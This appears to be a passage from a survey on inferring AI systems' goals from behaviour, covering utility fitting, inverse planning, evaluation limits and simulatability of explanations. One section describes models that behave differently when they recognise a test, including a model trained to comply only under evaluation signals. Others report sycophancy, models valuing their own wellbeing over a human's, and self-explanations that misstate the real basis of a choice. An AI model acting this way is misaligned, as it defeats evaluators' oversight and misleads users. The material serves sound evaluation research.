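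Suppose the robot enters a building with the post room on the left, the kitchen on the right and a charger beyond the kitchen. The three destinations seem equally likely at first, and the robot makes the move that suits its goal 80% of the time. It turns right, which has a probability of 0.8 if it is heading for the kitchen or the charger and 0.2 if it is heading for the post room. The probabilities become 44% for the kitchen, 44% for the charger and 11% for the post room. The robot then passes the kitchen door, a move that suits only the charger. The probability of the charger rises to 76%, while the kitchen falls to 19% and the post room to 5%.

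Ranking the possible goals is more honest than naming only the charger, but the ranking depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who initially thought the kitchen nine times as likely as the charger would still favour the kitchen after seeing the same evidence. If the robot is patrolling the corridor, more evidence won't reveal it, because patrolling is not on the list of possible goals.

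The goals on the list also matter in Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, which borrowed a model of politeness from psychology. In each scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of, say, a cake that the speaker privately rates at one to five stars. The language model picks the speaker's reply from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues assumed that replies are noisily rational and that the value of a reply u is a weighted sum,

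The utility of an utterance, U(u), is a weighted sum of how well it informs (weight ω₁), how good it makes the listener feel (ω₂), and how well it projects a chosen image (ω₃).

The number φ represents the image a speaker wants to project, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The researchers then computed which values of φ, the weights and the noise setting best explained the replies.

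Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that did not, so they appeared to give more weight to being informative. Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted their fitted values in broadly the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions shifted people's. The researchers also fitted the politeness model to two smaller models at points throughout their training. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to affect them more than the choice of feedback dataset.

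On held-out data, the fitted numbers had about half the prediction error of randomly chosen ones, but this is a weak test, since a model with different goals might have done better still. When the prompt told the language models to make someone feel good, the fitted weights mainly shifted from information to image, rather than towards the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a signature of sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of the truth. That interpretation calls for caution because the difference between being kind and wanting to seem kind comes from the equations, and the researchers acknowledge that goals designed to describe people may not be the best ones for describing language models.

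### Utilities from forced choices

Another way to look for a language model's goals is to ask it to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked for the preferred one, with only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. In their version, the utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μₓ with a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

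P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Some set of utilities will always fit a preference between two outcomes. However, 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the fit must account for them with only two numbers per outcome. It would fail if a model often preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle, and the utilities predicted choices better as models became more capable. The models' answers really are coherent, but this does not show where the coherence comes from. A model that ranked outcomes by how favourably people write about them would also give coherent answers.

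Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then used the curves to compare countries. GPT-4o's utilities implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. They also placed the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Critics object that these preferences depend on how the question is framed. Suppose a model answers "A" to a question whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so this model would appear to choose each outcome half the time, as if it were indifferent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a model must answer with a single fragment of text, the program picks the fragment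 by exactly the exp(βQ) formula. But the scores in the formula belong to labels such as "A" rather than to the outcomes, and Buchanan and Foster found that choices depended on both an option's position and which other options were offered. Abels and colleagues cite studies in which choices also changed with the method of asking, the role given to the model, and how much it reasoned first.

A preference measured in one setting may not carry over to others, even if swapping the order of the options has cancelled a preference for "A". Abels and colleagues gave three language models 15 tests of preference, ten established and five new, and had them play three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. The models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests but almost none in the games, where they also gave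 less weight to the environment. Poor planning doesn't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than expected from the tests.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged best. Judges who did not know what was promised preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the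 28 combinations, so there was room for improvement. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, which suggests that the models did not ignore the promises.

This is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general motive. It is weaker evidence that the preferences are meaningless, since a conscientious translator may also do equally good work whether or not the sponsor funds their favourite charity. Preferences about the work itself seem to matter more. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models start whichever task they chose. Several models had large position biases, which the study estimated separately and removed. The remaining preferences were again more coherent in more capable models. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting a list, than when it was creative.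 They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

Fitting methods can recover a goal that someone has deliberately given a model. Buchanan and Foster trained a particular attitude to risk into a model at two different strengths, and recovered both from choices the model had not seen in training. Abels and colleagues instructed their models to adopt 23 sets of priorities, and the fitted priorities had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with the instructions, depending on the game. But models told to care only about the environment had a fitted environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. When nobody has installed a goal, researchers also have no known goal to compare with the fitted one.

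### Habits and scripts

Inverse reinforcement learning will produce a reward function for anything that moves, including things that have no goals. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) give the example of an apple falling off a table, and argue that an observer should first work out what counts as an agent. In a small simulated grid, their program learned to imitate an agent heading for a corner while a decoy wandered at random. The noisy-rationality model offers some protection against mistaking a random wanderer for an agent, because the fitted β will be close to zero. It offers less protection against mistaking habits for preferences, because habits are regular enough to look like them.

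The order of the robot's trips can reveal a habit. If each trip were a separate choice with an 80% chance of the path, the robot would switch routes about 32 times in 100 trips. If it switched only four times, it was mostly repeating its last choice. Abels and colleagues model this habit by adding b to βQ(s, a) in the formula when a is the agent's previous action. A positive b makes repetition more likely. They also allow for short-sighted planning and occasional random choices. The full model predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed almost perfect pursuit of a goal. But a low contribution to a shared fund could still come from selfishness or from poor planning, and the researchers say that fitting both together does not guarantee that the model will separate them correctly.

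A few switches don't prove a habit either, since the grass may have been wet for the first 80 days and dry for the last 20. A better test is to remove the supposed reason for the behaviour. If the gardener replaces the lawn with paving and the robot still goes round, avoiding grass no longer explains its route.

A script is a more elaborate habit, a fixed set of instructions such as "wait for the green light, then go". Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, and that inferring goals and beliefs is slow and often unnecessary. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. It then ranks the programs as Bayesian inverse planning ranks goals, with a preference for shorter ones. Each program predicts one action at every step and gives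 the others a small chance, to allow for noise. If there are six possible actions and the chance of noise is 10%, the predicted action gets 90% and each of the others gets 2%. Each correct prediction therefore makes a program 45 times more probable relative to one that predicted wrongly, so a few steps can be enough to identify the most likely program.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a simulated grid where agents moved around obstacles and carried coloured blocks. It predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than direct imitation, a language model's guesses or a form of inverse planning. It predicted human players' actions about as accurately as other people did. When an agent moved to a new layout, the programs ROTE had inferred from the old one still predicted its actions better than the rival methods did. However, the test suited a method that infers programs, because the artificial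 agents ran ten programs that the researchers had written and the human players acted out the same ten routines.

A household simulation was a fairer test, because the agents doing chores were language models rather than fixed programs. ROTE again beat the other methods, including inverse planning, at predicting which of 19 tools an agent would use next. But it did worse when the researchers forced its programs into a rigid list of stages, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such tasks better than rigid scripts. In the grid, ROTE beat people at predicting some repetitive routines, such as moving in an L-shape, but people were better at predicting an agent moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

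A script explains an agent's behaviour better than a goal does if the agent repeats the same steps even when they no longer achieve anything. A goal is the better explanation if the steps change but the result stays the same. For example, if an agent has been moving pink blocks to a corner and finds another route when someone obstructs the usual one, a list of its old moves will no longer predict what it does, but the goal of getting the blocks to the corner will still predict where they end up. If the agent meets no obstacles, an observer may be unable to tell whether it is following a script or pursuing a goal.

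## Why several explanations fit the same behaviour

Underdetermination means that several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence. More evidence often removes it. For example, an observer who blocks an agent's usual route can see whether it was following a script or pursuing a goal. But some explanations of a system's goals fit equally well even when the observer knows everything the system would ever do. Others differ only in their predictions for situations the observer has not seen, which may be the ones that matter most.

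### Any goal fits any behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on its goal and on its planner, the process that turns the goal into actions, mistakes included. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer can work out the planner and the reward function from the policy. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy, π, and exactly how the environment works. The observer has to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the policy, so that p(R) = π.

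Any behaviour fits any reward function if we can freely choose the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be a brilliant player who wants to lose. Formally, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

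Most of these planners are absurd, but three of the absurd explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are especially hard to rule out. Suppose the delivery robot takes the path when the gate is open and crosses the lawn when it is closed. The natural explanation is that the robot wants to save time, dislikes grass and plans well. The table lists the three degenerate explanations.

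| How the planner chooses | Rewards with the gate open | Rewards with the gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rewards and follows a fixed list of actions | path 0, lawn 0 | path 0, lawn 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | path 1, lawn 0 | path 0, lawn 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | path −1, lawn 0 | path 0, lawn −1 |

In every row, the robot takes the path when the gate is open and the lawn when it is closed. The same construction works for any policy. Let R_π(s, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A greedy planner given R_π will reproduce the policy, and so will an anti-greedy planner given −R_π. In general, reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged, so if an agent's behaviour can be explained as pursuing a goal, it can also be explained as consistently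 acting against the opposite goal.

All these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so someone who only wants to predict the robot need not choose between them, but the choice matters to someone who wants to help it. If the robot wants to save time and avoid grass, a helper should keep the gate open. If its reward is always zero, there is nothing to help with. If it wants to do whatever it already does, the helper should leave it alone, and if it wants the opposite, the helper should push it onto the lawn whenever the gate is open. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes that policy lose at least half as much reward as the worst possible policy would.

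Other ambiguities about an agent's goals are less serious. An observer who cannot tell the scale of an agent's rewards can still learn the order of its preferences. If the agent is perfectly rational, an observer can narrow down its goals by watching it in enough environments. Neither of these facts helps when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. Methods that assume noisy rationality avoid this problem by fixing in advance the form of the planner, the process that turns goals into actions, but they can go wrong when the agent's mistakes are systematic.

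### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

Occam's razor usually rules out absurd explanations, because they tend to be more complicated than sensible ones. To test whether this works for explanations of behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the policy, which might take 50 extra bits. A few more instructions, perhaps another 50 bits, turn the program for the policy into any of the degenerate explanations. The degenerate explanations therefore need at most 1,000,100 bits, and no other explanation that fits the behaviour can be more than 100 bits shorter.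 Reversing the true planner and the true reward function also adds few bits, since it takes little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every human bias and its exact size. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation on which people simply do what they do can leave out whether this was a mistake, and how large. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures, and even one person's can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one set of judgements seems to add information that the behaviour does not contain.

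This part of the argument is much weaker than the rest. An explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. If human brains contain something like goals and something like a planner, the shortest program for human behaviour might work by computing both. The degenerate explanations would then have to include that program and add a few instructions, making them slightly longer than the true one. A few bits can matter, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves an explanation's initial probability with every extra bit, so an explanation ten bits longer is initially about a thousand times less likely.

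However, which explanation gains those ten bits depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the program for the true explanation is the single character "0" and the programs for all its rivals are very long. The length of the shortest program for an explanation differs between any two languages by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to languages, including ordinary programming languages, in which a few basic operations are short, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. Someone could choose a language that makes human-like goals short instead, but that would assume something about goals before looking at any behaviour.

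Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not help, because a planner that ignores its reward function runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours a reward of zero everywhere, since no reward function is simpler. Penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy planner.

### What observers have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake in pursuing them. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people use them constantly. If a man runs for a bus and just misses it, onlookers conclude that he wanted to catch it, although his behaviour also fits a desire to miss it narrowly. People often agree in such judgements, and since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions beyond a preference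 for simple explanations.

Assumptions we use to explain people and animals may not suit AI. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose drives are fairly clear. If we assume a dog wants food, we can infer from its actions whether it believes someone has left a meal unattended. A language model's drives, if it has any, are much less clear, so an observer has to infer its goals and beliefs together from the same actions.

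### Knowing the goal is not enough

Even if we knew what an AI system wanted, we might not be able to predict what it would do, because its decisions also depend on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can predict when the goal is known. The paper assumes that the system always makes the decision it expects to turn out best, based on an internal model of cause and effect that the observer cannot see. The observer knows what counts as a good outcome and has seen what follows from every available decision.

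They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the consequences of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. This is plausible for a system that learned there by trial and error. As long as nothing changes, the observer can predict a grounded system by working out which decision is best.

Bellot and colleagues use a medical AI to show what can happen when something does change. The AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and each patient either recovers or does not. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways nobody records. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. In the table, A and B are two internal models the AI might have, and a 1 in the recovery columns means the patient recovers.

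| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovery at usual blood pressure, A and B (treatment 0 / treatment 1) | Recovery with blood pressure fixed at 1, A (treatment 0 / treatment 1) | Recovery with blood pressure fixed at 1, B (treatment 0 / treatment 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
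| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

At patients' usual blood pressure, the two models make the same predictions and an AI with either one will prefer treatment 1, so no amount of data from the original patients could have shown the doctors which model their AI had. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A expects recovery rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so it still chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so it switches to treatment 0.

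The two models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Their predictions differ for the other 60% of patients, because the record doesn't show how those patients would respond at a blood pressure of 1. As far as the observer knows, the drug could lead all or none of them to recover under either treatment.

This reasoning also limits what the observer can predict. Under treatment 1, 40% of all patients had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered. The AI must therefore expect a recovery rate of at least 0.4 with the second drug, and could expect up to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Under treatment 0, the corresponding share is 20%, so the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Because these ranges overlap, the AI could prefer either treatment.

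Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when someone fixes a variable at a known value. In the medical example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if the worst case for treatment 1 beats the best case for treatment 0:

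P₁(y, z) > P₀(y, z) + 1 − P₀(z).

Here P₁(y, z) is the share of patients on treatment 1 who had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered, P₀(y, z) is the same share for treatment 0, and P₀(z) is the share of patients on treatment 0 who had a blood pressure of 1. The condition fails because 0.4 is less than 0.8. If 90% of patients had started with a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 had cured all of them while treatment 0 had cured half, the condition would hold, because 0.9 > 0.45 + 0.1. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. So a system is more predictable in a new situation if the old environment often resembled that situation.

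Watching a system in several environments narrows the ranges further. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no record of past behaviour can rule out any decision. The ranges also widen if the AI's beliefs are slightly wrong or if it pursues a substitute for the intended goal, such as its own idea of health. If the observer knows nothing about how that substitute relates to recovery, the record again can't rule out any decision.

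Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even when the environment stays the same. For example, an observer may want to know whether an AI believes that a patient's outcome would have been the same if the patient had belonged to another group, which is one definition of fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that every possible record of the AI's behaviour is consistent both with a belief that group makes no difference and with a belief that it makes a large difference.

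These limits are worst-case because they cover every internal model that fits the record, however contrived, regardless of how likely each one is. An observer who assumes more about how the system works can predict more, but those assumptions may be wrong.

### Systems that can recognise a test

In the medical example, the new drug changed the decision by accident. A system might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that this limits what tests can show about alignment, which is how well a system's goals match those its developers intended. If two accounts of a system's goals predict the same test results, those results cannot show which account is correct. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

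The theorem assumes that the tests cover only finitely many situations, that the system may respond to cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that at least two accounts of its goals predict the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, and the proof does not require the system to recognise tests. For example, a calculator that goes wrong only for numbers above a million will pass every test with smaller numbers.

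A system that can recognise tests could misbehave in half of all ordinary situations and still pass every test. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, whereas 300 random tests would have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of situations at random.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid that contains lava. In 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge, while in ordinary use they appear only half the time. An agent that always avoids lava passes the tests, but so does one that merely follows guardrails, or one that takes risky shortcuts whenever there are few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the signal was only implicit. This shows that such systems can exist, but not that developers are likely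 to produce one by accident.

The grid also shows that a tester could expose both unreliable agents by removing the guardrails. For any finite set of tests, some rival account may survive, but a different set may eliminate it. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result", and the theorem does not estimate how probable the surviving accounts are.

A second result limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in ordinary use. The probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I), where I is the information that all the system's observations give it about whether it is in a test. If the system cannot tell the settings apart, I is zero and it must behave the same way in both. If it can guess correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most ten percentage points. If it always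 guesses correctly, the formula sets no limit. More realistic tests are therefore more informative, but a request that users make and testers never do is still evidence that the system is not in a test.

### Whether there is a right answer

If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, there may be nothing left to disagree about. Instrumentalists about goals hold that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in a way that the goal predicts well. The best-known source for this view is *True Believers* (1981) by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, although he also called himself a mild sort of realist.

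Dennett describes several ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, or we can assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside it. We can also take the intentional stance, where we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for people and for chess programs. According to Dennett, to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance.

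This standard seems too broad, since even a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove something similar about every deterministic policy: each is the only perfect policy for some combination of a goal and an environment, and usually for many. They therefore question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from everything else.

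Dennett answers that the lectern's supposed desire gives us no new predictions. We already knew that it would stay put and invented a desire to match. The same objection applies to all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. We have to know what the robot does before we can write down a reward for "whatever the robot does", a penalty for it, or a planner that lists the robot's actions. By contrast, an explanation in terms of time and grass can predict the robot's route through a garden that the observer has never seen.

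The objection does not rule out every rival explanation. A robot that hates saving time, but always chooses the actions that serve its preferences worst, would also take a predictable route through the new garden. Dennett excludes this explanation by assuming that the agent is rational and allowing for mistakes only where necessary. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, so their theorem still applies to the intentional stance.

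Dennett thinks that goals are more than convenient fictions. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body, including the finger movements that place an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. We can describe that pattern only by talking about what people believe and want. But when two interpretations predict about equally well, and better than any others, Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which is correct.

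He expected this to be rare for people, because complicated systems allow fewer interpretations. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank, so little about it makes its state a belief about heat in particular. If we give it eyes, knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it becomes much harder to imagine anything else its states could be about.

Philosophers disagree about when an AI system counts as having agency or beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if it is useful to treat AI systems as agents, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes the view that a system has a belief whenever it can be interpreted as having it from the stricter view that the system must also meet further conditions. Under the stricter view, two systems could behave identically even though only one of them had beliefs.

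Realists hold that a system's goals are facts about the system, whether or not anyone finds them useful for prediction. Their best argument is that goals that explain past behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in the future. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, and two opposite goals could explain why. If she wants money, she may have judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

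If Alice knew Bob had the weaker hand, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted to flatter him. She seems to have a definite goal even before someone shows her the cards. The medical AI supports the same point about beliefs, because its internal model determines which treatment it would choose with the new drug, even if the doctors never try it.

An instrumentalist can accept both examples by requiring an explanation to predict what a system would do in new situations as well as what it has done so far. The remaining disagreement is much smaller and concerns explanations that make the same predictions in every situation. A realist can say that the system's internal workings still make one of them correct. For example, Alice might be running a program that estimates her chances from her cards. But reading the program helps us identify the correct explanation only if we know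 what the program's parts represent.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals are objective properties of a system. They criticise a measure that scores a system by how well assuming it pursues a given goal predicts its actions. They consider a mouse that seems to want cheese in a maze. If the maze has no cheese, no strategy for getting cheese is better than wandering at random, so the mouse's behaviour cannot show whether it is looking for cheese. If there are two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

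Their more basic objection is that nobody can say exactly which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or just to stop being hungry. Looking inside might not help, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about large AI systems, since the tasks were artificial and very simple, and they acknowledge that the problem may have been the classifier.

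They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the framework used to study it, and reveals no underlying property of the system. The first claim is right, but the second does not follow from it. As Dennett points out, we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. An experimenter could also answer many questions about exactly what the mouse wants. If it ignores a yellow block and runs to white cheese, it was not just looking for something yellow, although bread might also have satisfied it.

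## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts new behaviour

People can measure how well an explanation predicts what a system does, even if they disagree about what the system really wants. Someone predicts the system's outputs on new inputs without seeing the explanation, then predicts them again with it. The explanation's score is how much the predictions improve. Simulatability is the usual name for how well an observer with an explanation can predict a system's outputs.

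The round without the explanation matters because people can often predict a system unaided. Suppose someone explains a spam filter by saying that it blocks messages offering free money. An observer given this explanation might predict 95% of the filter's decisions, but might have predicted 94% just by knowing what spam looks like. The explanation would then have improved the observer's accuracy by only one percentage point.

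### From fitted formulas to written explanations

Fidelity, a simple version of this test used for surrogate models, measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the system's. But a surrogate can match a classifier closely without helping a person predict anything. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people's predictions directly, using LIME and four other methods on text and tables of data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with tables, and a method based on typical examples helped people predict how a changed input would affect the output. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

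Explanations written in ordinary language can also give away the answer. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and explains its choice by writing that they are likely to be exhausted. An observer can then pick "exhaustion" without learning anything about how the model chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

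They dealt with this by training a small language model as the observer and sorting the explanations into two groups, according to whether the observer could guess the output from the explanation alone. They then averaged the improvement in the two groups, so that the larger group would not dominate. With one method's explanations, the observer correctly predicted 93.7% of a model's judgements about how two sentences were related, but the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points because the explanations that did not give away the answer tended to mislead the observer. Explanations written by people scored +4.3 points on the same task and +14.7 on common-sense questions.

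Another solution is to ask the model about a different input from the one it explained. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, we would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to such inputs. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it would not be hard to find.

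Chen and colleagues measured the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is the share of a reader's predictions from an explanation that are correct, and generality is higher when the explanation applies to a wider variety of questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", though it may be less precise. On yes-or-no factual questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, although the raters' plausibility judgements correlated with one another at 0.39. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

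However, the test never had readers make predictions without the explanation, so an explanation could get credit for predictions they would have made anyway. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had both people and language models make predictions with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also makes this comparison, and changes only the question, keeping the background text fixed.

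### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Raw improvements are hard to compare, because a predictor who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

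Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it. The score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the mistakes, net of any new ones it caused. An improvement from 90% to 93% also scores 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means it made predictions worse. The score is unreliable when accuracy is already high without the explanation. At 98%, gaining one percentage point by chance raises the score by 0.5.

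Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, from the very small Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered two-choice questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave a company, and explained its answers. The researchers matched each question with a similar one to make 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the questions described real or simulated people, and the two people in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The seventh, Moral Machines, consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the two dilemmas in a pair involved the same kinds of people in different numbers.

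Five language models acted as predictors. In both rounds, they saw the first question, the tested model's answer to it, and the second question. They saw the explanation only in the second round. Explanations from each of the 18 models improved predictions on average, with scores from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a score of 35%. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

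No explanation could have scored 100%, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Qwen 3 32B's explanations scored 36%, while a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%. Scores also varied by subject, averaging 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30%.

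Depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer for between about 5% and 15% of explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though the count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

One of these explanations came from GPT-5.2. A car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it is generally better to stay on course than to swerve into people. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. By its explanation, GPT-5.2 should have continued again, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. A preference for saving women would explain both answers. Chance could also explain them, since each model answered each question only once, but this is less likely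 because Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and broke it in the same way.

These results may not hold for other kinds of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used different tasks and tested explanations from two Qwen models with five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not improve the predictions. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour.

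### Choosing the test inputs

The score depends heavily on which new inputs the predictor is given. Inputs that are too similar to the original test very little. For example, inserting a random word into a question often leaves the answer unchanged, whether or not the explanation is accurate. Changing a single feature is more informative, but it cannot test whether the explanation captures how features interact, such as chest pain mattering more in older patients.

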